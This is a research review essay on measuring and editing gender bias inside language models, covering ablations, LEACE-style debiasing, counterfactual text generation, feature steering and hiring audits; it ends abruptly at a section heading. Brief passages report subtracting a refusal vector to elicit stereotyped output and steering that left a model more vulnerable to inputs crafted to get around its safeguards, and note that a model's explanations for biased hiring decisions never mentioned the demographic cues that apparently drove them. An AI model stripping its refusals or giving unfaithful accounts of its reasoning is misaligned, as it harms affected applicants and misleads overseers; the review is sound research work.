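Some of the apparent neutrality may be a loss of grammatical accuracy. Veloso and Schütze switched off the five most important neurons in Olmo and counted the parts of speech among its ten most likely next words for stereotyped subjects. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. After "The nurse is nice, isn't", a verb is a grammatical error rather than a neutral alternative to "she".

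### Sharing neurons or sharing a direction?

Two concepts can be separable even if they share every neuron. In the earlier example of activations with only two numbers, factual gender might lie along (1, 1) and stereotypical gender along (1, −1), with "mother" at (3, 3) and "nurse" at (2, −2). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 3) and (0, −2), which halves both the factual part of "mother" and the stereotypical part of "nurse". Projecting out (1, −1) instead moves "nurse" to (0, 0) and leaves "mother" unchanged, because the two directions are perpendicular.

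If the stereotype lay along (1, 0), the projection would turn "mother" into (0, 3), removing half of its factual part along with the stereotype. If the stereotype lay along (1, 1), the projection would remove both parts entirely. How well an edit can separate the stereotype from the factual part therefore depends on the angle between their directions, which the neuron experiments don't measure.

Work on first names suggests that the directions are not perpendicular. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, built a gender direction from nine pairs of factual words, such as "she" and "he", and measured the positions of 470 first names along it in four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, a statement that Jody is a nurse is followed by a question about whether Jody is male or female. The activation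 at "Jody" moved towards female between the first and second mention of the name, but towards male when "comedian" replaced "nurse". The probability of answering "female" changed in the same way.

An and colleagues found this pattern across 28 occupations. Occupations with a higher share of women in a collection of real biographies generally moved a name further towards female. Names used by both women and men moved most, and in three of the four models strongly gendered names kept their gender whatever the job. A person might combine weak and strong evidence in roughly the same way, but Jody's job is poor evidence of Jody's own gender.

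The direction came entirely from factual gender words, yet a stereotype moves names along it, so projecting it out would remove some factual gender information along with some of the stereotype. The experiment doesn't establish that the two kinds of gender share a single direction, because An and colleagues measured only movement along the factual one, and a stereotype could also move names in others. A name's position along the factual direction was also an unreliable guide to bias. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted people's jobs from their biographies, feminine names made it more likely to recognize a nurse (a correlation of 0.66), but a name's position was only weakly related to the probability of "nurse" (0.12).

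A model's choice of pronoun can also be swayed by a stereotyped concept that doesn't describe the person. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) studied semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant concept in the prompt influences what the model writes about something else. Using 124 stereotyped concepts, it compared sentences like "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with versions that left the concept out. In four open models, engaging with the concept multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2, and only being near it multiplied them by about 1.9. On a log-odds scale, being near the concept had 81% of the effect of engaging with it.

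Nine models also answered direct questions about the person's gender. When the person merely passed by something feminine, "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. The prompts were short and in English, and the controls were imperfect, since even neutral concepts shifted pronouns slightly towards "she". Still, leakage makes it harder to remove a stereotype by editing only stereotyped nouns, because correcting the activation at "nurse" would not change the effect of a cosmetics shop across the street.

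### Sparing the factual part

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022), Limisiewicz and Mareček tried to separate stereotypes from factual gender information in a model's activations. They trained a probe that rotates the activations of two older models, BERT and ELECTRA, and gives each rotated dimension two weights. The stereotype weight reflects how useful the dimension is for predicting the stereotype attached to a profession, and the factual weight reflects how useful it is for predicting the gender of a pronoun in the sentence. The simple edit removes every dimension whose stereotype weight is above a threshold close to zero. The sparing edit does the same but keeps dimensions whose factual weight is larger than their stereotype weight.

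To measure the result, they compared the log odds of "he" over "she" with the noun visible to the model and with it hidden. They squared the difference and averaged it over 26 gendered nouns, where it should stay large, and 104 neutral professions, where it should shrink.

| Model and edit | Gendered nouns | Neutral professions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, unedited | 1.363 | 0.099 |
| Simple edit, top two layers | 0.267 | 0.015 |
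| Sparing edit, top two layers | 0.755 | 0.020 |
| ELECTRA, unedited | 1.360 | 0.367 |
| Simple edit, top layer | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| Sparing edit, top layer | 0.901 | 0.186 |

In BERT-large, both edits removed at least 80% of the stereotype, but the sparing edit kept 55% of the factual measure and the simple one only 20%. The measure is squared, so 55% corresponds to about three-quarters of the original strength. In ELECTRA, the sparing edit kept 66% of the factual measure, compared with 7% for the simple edit, but it removed less of the stereotype. These are small, old models tested on short sentences, but the results are hard to explain if the models store factual and stereotypical gender information identically.

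*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), the follow-up for larger models, changes the parameters of feedforward blocks instead of editing activations. It uses LEACE to make each block's output uncorrelated with the stereotype. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil prove that this leaves the correlation with factual gender unchanged under two conditions. The two signals must be independent once the activation is known, and they must correlate with the activation through perpendicular sets of directions, as in the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1). They consider the independence condition unlikely to hold in a real model, so they give up the guarantee and compare the signals one dimension at a time. They keep a dimension if its link to the stereotype is less than a chosen fraction of its link to factual gender.

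In Llama 2 13B, a few dimensions were strongly linked to factual gender, while hundreds were weakly linked to the stereotype. At a threshold of 0.05, the method removed between 304 and 782 dimensions from each of 12 layers and spared between 12 and 22. This erased about 99% of the stereotype's covariance with the activations, but also between 54% and 69% of factual gender's.

To test the output, they fitted a line to the models' predictions for professions and other nouns:

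P("he") − P("she") = a × stereotype score + b × factual score + constant

Both scores run from −1 for female to 1 for male. If b is 0.322, replacing a neutral word with a fully male one adds 0.322 to the gap. An ideal edit would bring a to zero and leave b unchanged.

| Model | Unedited, a and b | LEACE without sparing | Dual debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 and 0.311 | 0.118 and 0.171 | 0.128 and 0.187 |
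| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 and 0.322 | 0.098 and 0.159 | 0.119 and 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 and 0.333 | 0.084 and 0.157 | 0.140 and 0.209 |

In Llama 2 13B, dual debiasing halved the influence of stereotypes and cut that of factual gender by about a third. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe this as preserving factual gender to a significant extent, which is fair if the comparison is with LEACE alone. But sparing dimensions also preserved some of the stereotype. In Llama 3 8B, the factual coefficient was 1.9 times the stereotypical one without sparing and only 1.5 times with it. Sparing weakened the edit in that model without making it more selective. In Llama 2 13B, sparing did help, raising the ratio from 1.6 to 1.7.

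The same trade-off appears in translation. English sentences often show a doctor's gender only through a later pronoun, but the translation has to mark it on the noun. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how much better a translation model did on stereotyped cases than on unstereotyped ones, and how much better it did on men than on women. In Czech, dual debiasing with a threshold of 0.05 reduced the stereotype gap from 26.3 to 18.0 points but increased the gender gap from 2.1 to 14.6. Raising the threshold to 1, to preserve more factual gender information, reduced the gender gap to 7.2 but raised the stereotype gap to 22.4.

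### Changing the training text instead

A stereotype may be easier to separate from other knowledge about gender in the training text than in the model's activations, because in text "nurse" and "mother" are different words. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained versions of OLMo 2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found professions for which each model was biased. In the next batch of training documents, they swapped the pronouns that fitted the stereotype in any document that mentioned one of these professions. They then trained the model on the altered batch, leaving the rest of the text and the order of the documents unchanged.

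The test was WinoBias, whose sentences mention two professions and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The model has to identify who "she" is. After the swap, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both male and female stereotypes, and shrank more in the smaller model. Nadkarni and colleagues had altered 12.1% of the documents but only 0.6% of the tokens to reduce male bias in the smaller model.

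In principle this method can be selective, because it leaves most sentences about kings and mothers unchanged. But Nadkarni and colleagues did not test the models' knowledge of factual gender. Their swap also changed every matching pronoun in a document, whether or not it referred to the profession, so a text about a nurse and her mother could end up calling the mother "he". Enough of these documents might teach a model the wrong gender for mothers. The experiment covered only 500 steps of early training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so we don't know whether the effect would last.

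### Impossible, or only unachieved?

If stereotypical and factual gender information overlap in an activation, a fixed linear edit that removes everything linear about the stereotype must also remove the overlapping part of the facts, whatever threshold is chosen. The figures for dual debiasing are what we would expect if the overlap is large. However, this limit applies only to a particular layer. Signals that have merged by layer 26 may still be separate at layer 5, and the circuit results are compatible with that.

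The limit also assumes that the edit treats every activation alike. Before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the expected answer 91.5% of the time on factual prompts, such as those with "sister", and 67.7% of the time on stereotypical ones, such as those with "nurse", so it must have some information that distinguishes them. An edit could first check whether the text has established someone's gender and move the activation to the midpoint only if it hasn't. Bolukbasi and colleagues did a simple version of this for word tables by exempting words like "queen", and Li and colleagues' detector shows that a model's own activations can be used to determine when to steer.

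The check would be the hard part, because a list of exempt words isn't enough for "My brother, a nurse", where "brother" indicates gender and "nurse" carries the stereotype. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested also often lost track of which person a pronoun referred to. Names make the check harder still, because their link to gender falls somewhere between fact and stereotype. Separating the stereotype from knowledge about gender looks difficult but not impossible, and none of the edits tested so far has achieved it. Anyone who claims to have done so should report the odds of "she" over "he" after both "mother" and "nurse".

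## What else changes when gender is shifted?

If an edit turns "he" into "she" in a biography of a chemist, the person should still be a chemist. Checking this is difficult because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs produce different texts even without an edit. Suppose again that a model gives "she" 67%, "he" 24% and "they" 9%. Two independent draws disagree about half the time (1 − 0.67² − 0.24² − 0.09² is about 0.49), and two whole biographies will almost always differ. If the edited model then describes a schoolteacher instead of a chemist, the cause could be the edit or chance.

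Researchers can partly address the problem by generating thousands of biographies with and without the edit and comparing how many are about schoolteachers. This measures the edit's average effect, but not its effect on any one text, and it detects only the changes that researchers thought to count.

### Reusing the random draws

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the chance from the rest of the calculation. For every token in the vocabulary, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into g = −ln(−ln u). The model then chooses

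next token = the token with the largest value of (score + g)

The g values follow a Gumbel distribution. Choosing the token with the largest total therefore gives each token exactly its softmax probability of being chosen, so the texts have the same distribution as in ordinary sampling. Because all the randomness is in the g values, running an edited model with the same values produces the text it would have written under the same random draws, which is the counterfactual in the paper's title.

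Suppose the scores are 2 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they", and the g values are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2. The totals are 2.4, 1.9 and −0.2, so the model writes "she", the word with the highest total. If an edit lowers the score of "she" by 0.3, its total is 2.1, which is still the highest. If the edit lowers it by 1, the total is 1.4 and the model writes "he". Without an edit, the same g values reproduce the original text word for word, so any difference must come from the edit.

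Nobody recorded the g values for a text that already exists, but the text limits what they can have been, because each chosen token must have had the largest total at its position. The algorithm draws a plausible total for the chosen token, then draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts the scores from these totals to get the g values. Many sets of values fit, so one text can have several counterfactuals.

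Using Gumbel numbers assumes a particular way of choosing the token. A computer could instead lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a single number. In the example, "he" would span 0.67 to 0.91, so a draw of 0.80 would produce "he". If an edit lowered the score of "she" by 3, "he" would move to 0.09 to 0.76, and the same draw would produce "they", even though the edit hadn't changed the odds between "he" and "they". The Gumbel method prevents this because one token can replace another only if the edit raises its score relative to the other's. But some other sampling methods also prevent it, and they might give different counterfactuals.

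### Effects on text that isn't about gender

Ravfogel and colleagues first checked whether editing a model changed text that should have stayed the same. They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-2-XL or Llama 3 8B continue each one for up to 25 tokens, and then regenerated the continuation with an edited model. For gender they used MiMiC, which gives activations from text about men the same average and spread as activations from text about women.

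After the steering edits, the typical text matched its original for only about the first 30% of its length, compared with about 50% after edits to a single stored fact, such as the location of the Louvre, and 24% after instruction tuning, which retrains the whole model. In one example, the model placed an obscure moth in Sri Lanka before the gender edit and in New Guinea after it.

This measure is strict because once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so a harmless synonym near the start can lead to a very different sentence. If each token had the same chance of changing, about 9%, the first change in a typical 25-token text would come about 30% of the way through, so the result doesn't mean that the edit rewrote 70% of the content. On a second measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, the gender edit also caused more change (a similarity of about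 0.87, where 1 is identical) than the fact edits (0.98 and 0.99).

Some of this damage could be avoidable. The researchers applied MiMiC to every token, whether or not the text was about a man, so it also changed sentences with nothing to correct, such as one about a moth. A detector like the one Li and colleagues used for stereotyped answers might allow the edit to skip such sentences.

### A marketing professor moves to early childhood education

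In the main gender test, Ravfogel and colleagues had the Llama model continue 500 biographies of men from their opening words. All the original continuations used masculine pronouns. After the edit, 52.2% used only feminine pronouns, 23.2% still used only masculine ones, 16.6% mixed the two, and 7.6% had none.

The content often changed too. Kyle Thompson, who had taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management, taught early childhood education and child development as "she". Jeffrey Stanton's work changed from statistical genetics at a medical centre to educational technology at a school of education. But only the pronouns changed for Nicholas Benson, who remained a chemist with the same degree from the same university.

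The researchers compared how probable each word was in the original and edited texts. Apart from "she" and "her", the words that gained the most probability included "clinical", "psychology" and "literature", while those that lost the most included "complex", "novel" and "biostatistics". The researchers take the losses of "complex" and "novel" as a sign that the model encodes gender in a biased way. They may be right, but "Illinois" and "Texas" also gained and "Michigan" and "Purdue" also lost, which suggests that a fair amount of the list is noise.

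Some changes don't follow a stereotype. The paper prints five randomly chosen biographies from GPT-2-XL. None gained a feminine pronoun, and one went from "she" to "he". Jonathan Fleischmann remained "he" but moved from a department of education, where his interests included early childhood development, to a department of microbiology. Five texts are too few to measure anything, but they show that an edit can change someone's career without changing the intended pronoun.

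### Can the profession be held fixed?

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the profession changed and proposed a way to prevent it. They argue that reusing each token's g value makes the edited model more likely to repeat the original's words, even where their meaning has changed, but does little to preserve what the text was about.

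Their method applies the same idea to the profession instead of the tokens. A classifier reads the profession from the original text. The method then infers the random noise behind that profession and uses it to work out the profession under the edited model. Finally, it draws many continuations from the edited model and gives each one a weight:

weight of a text = its probability under the edited model × the probability that it describes the chosen profession

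Suppose the original person was a journalist, and 20% of the edited model's continuations describe a journalist while 80% describe a lawyer. If the method fixes the profession as "journalist", it will choose almost entirely from the 20%. The chosen continuation still comes from the edited model, so it usually keeps the new pronoun.

Pona and colleagues tested this on 250 biographies with GPT-2-XL and MiMiC. The most probable profession differed from the original in 40% of cases when they reused the token noise, and in 4% when they held the profession fixed. When they used groups devised by a language model instead of a list of professions, the figures were 38% and 12%. Both methods produced a similar mix of masculine and feminine pronouns, so holding the profession fixed had not simply undone the gender edit.

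The 40% is only a rough estimate of the damage. It includes changes in any direction, not just towards stereotypes, and the classifier makes mistakes (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85). In the paper's example, a male reporter becomes a woman who earns a law degree and now edits a weekly column. The classifier labelled her an attorney, but she could just as well count as a journalist.

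Holding the profession fixed also doesn't repair the edited model. Pona and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible noise, the method gives exactly the texts that the edited model would have produced anyway. If that model describes too many women as teachers, it will still do so in ordinary use. The method is useful for asking what a particular journalist's biography would look like with a different gender, provided that someone decides in advance which traits should stay the same and can draw many samples.

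### Turning an edited activation back into text

In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) use an encoder to turn a whole biography into one list of numbers, rather than continuing a text token by token. They edit that list, and a second model turns it back into words. This model drafts a text, computes the numbers for its draft, compares them with the edited list and revises the draft, repeating the process several times.

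The second model makes mistakes even without an edit, and sometimes changes dates or places. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared each edited text with a version that had been through the same process unedited. Several of the remaining differences lowered the person's professional status or added stereotyped details:

- A lawyer called Barry Wax became "Ms. Wax" and gained a practice that included family law. With a stronger edit, she worked in "all areas of family law", including child custody.
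- A children's doctor certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners.
- A man in Arkansas with the credentials of an MD became a woman with those of an RN, a registered nurse.
- In biographies of doctors, "Ms" often replaced "Dr."

The word counts follow a similar pattern. When the edit turned men into women, "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" became more common, and "hardware" and "enterprise" became rarer. When it turned women into men, "developer" and "managers" became more common, and "caring" and "classrooms" became rarer. The lists also contain noise, including meaningless strings of digits.

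The stronger edit, MiMiC+, applies MiMiC and then moves the activation further along the line between the two group averages. Avitan and colleagues found that biographies generated with MiMiC+ overused markers of the new gender and contained more invented, stereotyped information. Raters judged 88% of the men's biographies to be about women after MiMiC+, only slightly more than the 86% after MiMiC.

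They also tested LEACE, which is meant to erase gender instead of reversing it. Each row of the table shows the raters' judgements of 100 biographies before and after an edit.

| Edit | Judged male | Judged female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, men to women | 90%, then 9% | 10%, then 86% | 0%, then 5% |
| MiMiC, women to men | 3%, then 82% | 97%, then 17% | 0%, then 1% |
| LEACE on men's biographies | 92%, then 64% | 5%, then 32% | 3%, then 4% |
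| LEACE on women's biographies | 11%, then 66% | 85%, then 26% | 4%, then 8% |

After LEACE, about two-thirds of the biographies read as male. The edit succeeded in that the original gender made almost no difference to the result, but very few of the texts were neutral. English biographies almost always use "he" or "she", so the second model usually wrote one or the other, and more often "he". Removing gender from the activations can therefore still turn most of the women in a text into men.

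Most of these changes would not show up in perplexity, a standard measure of text quality, because a sentence about a nurse is as fluent as one about a doctor. Avitan and colleagues measured perplexity with Mistral 7B and found 18.2 for the unedited reconstructions, 18.3 after MiMiC and 19.1 after the stronger version. Readers did notice a loss of readability, but only when MiMiC changed women to men. They preferred the original in 71 of 100 of those pairs, compared with 41 when it changed men to women.

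The edited biographies were still useful as training data. A classifier that predicts professions had a gender gap of 14.3 points when trained on the original biographies alone, and 10.6 points when the training data also included the MiMiC+ versions. Deleting the gendered words instead gave a gap of 11.2 points. The edit that added the most stereotypes reduced the gap most. This may be because the edited texts kept their original profession labels, so the classifier learned that "she" and "maternal" are poor evidence about someone's job.

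### What happened when Anthropic turned features up and down?

Biographies can reveal changes of profession, but other side effects may appear on tests that seem unrelated to gender. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early example, using the now outdated Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, added each one to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20, and ran the same tests each time.

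All 29 features had relatively little effect on general knowledge, measured by MMLU, at strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. One of them was the "gender bias awareness" feature that had led the model to explain the stereotype about nurses. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes the model's answer to the same nurse prompt at a strength of 12. The model no longer completed the sentence and instead rambled about how few men teach in elementary schools.

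Within the usable range, raising the strength of this feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age, so someone looking at the texts that activate it would not have predicted the increase in age bias.

An automated process had named the features based on the texts that activate them. A feature that is active when people discuss gender bias might make the model less biased, or it might make the model draw on stereotypes more often. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender bias in its answers, which BBQ counted as bias. In the political tests, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%.

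Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", were more useful and tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall score by about 3% and the age score by 17%. The neutrality feature also slightly reduced the number of correct answers, but the multiple-perspectives feature did not. As with the steering vectors built from BBQ questions, either feature might lower bias scores simply by making the model choose "unknown" more often.

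The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. They also steered the model while it read the question, so it may have misread some questions instead of answering them differently. The 29 features are also a tiny fraction of the millions in the model.

Prompts can have side effects too. Durmus et al. told the model to adopt various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time with a prompt that generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% with one that generally opposed them. They did not run the comparison for gender. People's views on the two subjects are correlated, so a model asked to play someone with one view may reasonably infer the other. A model that infers a woman's profession from her gender is doing something similar, but researchers want to prevent that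 inference.

### Gender and race in a chat model

The link between gender and age in Claude 3 Sonnet has a parallel in Llama 2 7B Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2 7B. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) made separate steering vectors for gender, race and religious bias by subtracting activations for anti-stereotyped answers from activations for stereotyped ones. Like the BBQ vectors, these contrast kinds of answer rather than "he" and "she".

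The gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Adding a race vector of length 1 therefore also moves the activation 0.8 along the gender vector. In the base model, before chat training, the similarity was much lower and tended to fall in later layers. Lu and Rimsky suggest that training with human feedback taught the model to refuse to discuss all these subjects, and so made it distinguish less between them.

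The model's responses fit this explanation. Adding any of the bias vectors made it apologize and call the prompt offensive, even when the prompt was only "The woman worked as a". Getting stereotyped answers also required subtracting a vector for refusal. With refusal subtracted, adding the race vector led the model to describe the woman as teaching underprivileged children and the man as a software engineer at Google, and to produce a violent stereotype about a Muslim man. Adding the gender vector instead led it to describe both the woman and the man as doctors.

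These are single responses, and the unsteered model already gave stereotyped answers about gender, so they are weak evidence that the race vector caused the gender stereotypes. The similarity of the vectors is better evidence, but it is harder to say what they share. All of them contrast stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, so they might include a general preference for the stereotyped option. But Lu and Rimsky built the vectors the same way for both models, so this can't easily explain why the vectors were closer together in the chat model.

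*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, also found a difference between pretrained and fine-tuned models that summary scores did not show. In pretrained models, steering against social bias made stereotyped outputs less likely, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly made unrelated outputs less likely.

A model can look less biased on StereoSet even if it chooses the stereotype as often as before. In an invented example, a model prefers a relevant continuation 80% of the time and the stereotype 60% of the time, so its score is 80 × 40/50 = 64. If steering makes irrelevant continuations less likely, so that the model prefers a relevant one 90% of the time, the score rises to 72, although the model still prefers the stereotype 60% of the time.

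Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that an edit aimed at one behaviour also affects others. The closer bias vectors in Llama 2 Chat are consistent with this hypothesis, but three vectors from one model aren't enough to establish it. If they are right, results from base models such as GPT-2 will underestimate the side effects in the chat models that people use.

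### Which side effects do researchers test for?

Most papers on steering check only whether the model still works in general. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, which is the extent to which an edit changes only its target. General specificity means the model remains fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behaviour stays the same, and robust specificity means it stays the same even on unusual or hostile inputs. Of the 12 earlier papers and benchmarks they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

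Their own experiments concern refusals, but they show why all three matter. In one, they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a difference in means to stop it from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Compliance with those requests rose from 84% to 92%. The safety score on harmful requests fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93, but fell from 0.55 to 0.27 when the requests included text designed to get around the model's safeguards.

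For a gender edit, control specificity would cover a person's profession, title and age, other kinds of bias, and factual gender, which most edits also weaken. Robust specificity would mean checking these again in long passages, in text about several people, or when a user tries to bring back the stereotype. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, also separates the behaviour researchers want to change from others that may shift with it. Its results suggest that each model needs its own check, because side effects differ between models.

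General tests are still worth running. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often reduces performance considerably, and recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking perplexity on good text. But tests of general knowledge aren't designed to detect side effects such as a paediatrician becoming a nurse.

Averages can also hide side effects that cancel out. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning, rather than steering, improved a model's answers for the five simulated groups of people it had represented worst. The other 58 groups showed no significant change on average, but sorting them by country revealed that bias had moved from some countries to others. A gender edit could similarly make a model's portrayal of engineers more balanced and its portrayal of nurses less so, without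 changing the average.

### Tracing a side effect to its cause

Kyle Thompson's move to early childhood education has at least two possible explanations, both based on correlations in the training data. The biographies used to fit the edit may have differed in subject as well as gender, so the edit changed both. Or the edit may have changed only the pronoun, and the model's own associations between pronouns and subjects then made a different subject more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't distinguish between them.

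Ravfogel and colleagues' method could test whether the subject changes because of the edit or because of the model's own associations. A researcher could take the unedited model, replace "he" with "she" by hand, and generate the rest of the text with the same g values. If the subject still changed to early childhood education, the model's associations would be enough to explain it, and a better steering vector wouldn't help. If the subject stayed marketing, the edit could then be refitted on biographies of women and men in the same field. Matching job titles is not enough, because Ravfogel and colleagues fitted their edit only on professors and the subjects still shifted.

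Matched texts can't remove a side effect that comes from shared parts of the model. If the model uses some of the same direction for gender bias and race bias, even a perfectly balanced dataset will give a vector that affects both. To test for this, a researcher can remove the shared part of the vector and see what changes:

g′ = g − (g·r) r

Here g is the gender vector and r is the race vector, both of length 1, and g′ is g with the part it shares with r removed. With a similarity of 0.8, g′ has only 0.6 of the original length, so it has to be scaled up again for a fair comparison. If g′ still changes answers about gender but not about race, the shared part caused the side effect and can be left out of the edit. If both effects disappear, the two kinds of bias are entangled along that direction. Goyal and Daumé tried a similar correction for refusals. The model still refused most ordinary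 harmful requests but became more vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards, so a successful correction also needs testing on unusual inputs.

Excessive strength is easier to recognize. The researcher repeats the tests at several strengths, in both directions, and compares the results with those for a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does just as much damage, the damage comes from the size of the edit and has little to do with gender. The child-custody practice that appeared only under the stronger edit, and the rambling at a strength of 12, look like effects of strength. The rise in age bias in Claude 3 Sonnet does not, because it occurred at strengths that left general knowledge mostly intact.

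That rise might come from parts of the model that handle both gender and age bias, or from a wrong label. A feature named "gender bias awareness" may represent something broader, such as any discussion of stereotypes, which would explain its effect on age bias. To test this, researchers would need to label the feature by its effect on the output as well as by the texts that activate it. They could steer with it on questions about gender, age, disability and a neutral topic such as the weather, and see which answers change and in which direction. If every kind of bias increases by a similar amount, the label is too narrow, but if only gender and age bias increase, the model may link those two subjects in particular.

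## What happens to hiring, lending and other decisions when gender is shifted inside the model?

When a model screens job applicants or rates borrowers, its output may be a single word, and one answer isn't enough to tell whether gender affected it. Some researchers have used edits like those in the earlier sections to neutralize the model's representation of gender, so that it can't influence the decision. Others have varied that representation and checked whether the decision changes, to test for bias.

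### Resumes with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks tried to make hiring decisions fairer. They took up to 120 real information technology resumes and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. A model then decided whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

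When the prompt gave no details about the employer, the instructions seemed to work, and the average gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring women over men and Black candidates over White ones.

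The largest of these gaps were racial. The table shows the gender gap for the four open models, calculated as the women's interview rate minus the men's, in percentage points, and averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | No employer details | Meta's details | Meta's details, with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
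| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The size of the gap depended a good deal on how the instruction was worded. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral's gap was 3.7 points after the long text on equal opportunity and 11.3 points after an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. Commercial models from 2024 and 2025 behaved similarly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 63.3% of the women and 53.8% of the men after the short legal reminder.

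Asking a model to explain itself did not reliably reduce bias. With Meta's details in the prompt, asking for brief reasoning removed the measurable bias on average, but the bias returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when the name and pronouns did. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It recommended "Tamika Williams" because skills from a military career in IT were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same resume, partly because the experience was mostly military. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models, found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias.

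Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the preference for women, but deleting that language left the preference about as strong. Other audits have also found a preference for women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that ten of thirteen models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the well-known models, favoured men, by 1.92 points. In most of these models, an edit that neutralized gender would therefore remove women's advantage.

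### What the edit achieves and what it costs

The edit is the affine one described earlier, with gender and race both set to their midpoints. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in short scenarios written by a language model, not in resumes, so the hiring tests also showed that the directions worked on a different kind of text. Every average gap fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below 1. Because the edit neutralized race and gender together, the results don't show how much the gender direction would have achieved alone.

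Deleting applicants' names is a simple alternative to editing the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 resumes in a standard Japanese format. An instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but deleting the name eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women. However, other details can reveal an applicant's race or gender. When Karvonen and Marks left out the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black or a mostly White university, Mistral favoured the first group by 7.6 points. With the edit, it favoured the second group by 1.0 point, although Karvonen and Marks had not used clues of this kind to develop the edit. They did not run the equivalent test for gender, for example with a women's college.

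The averages also hide some failures. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit widened the gender gap from 3.6 to 5.4 points under one instruction. Under another, it turned a 0.5-point gap in favour of women into a 3.2-point gap in favour of men. These results largely cancel out in the average of 0.7. Some of this may be chance, since 5.4 points is a difference of only 12 decisions among 222 pairs of resumes.

General ability declined little in most of the models. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral and 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 is also the family that broke when the directions were simply zeroed.

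The edit had a larger side effect on how strict the model is, which MMLU can't detect. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. The correction of bias can't fully explain this rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute changes like it mainly to that. Before the edit, the model accepted 58.6% of Black candidates, the most favoured of the four groups. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of every group, so it had become more lenient towards everyone. In a test with General Motors' details and the demand for the top 10%, acceptance under one instruction rose from 56% to 80%, which would give an employer equal treatment but a much less useful filter.

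### What do equal rates establish?

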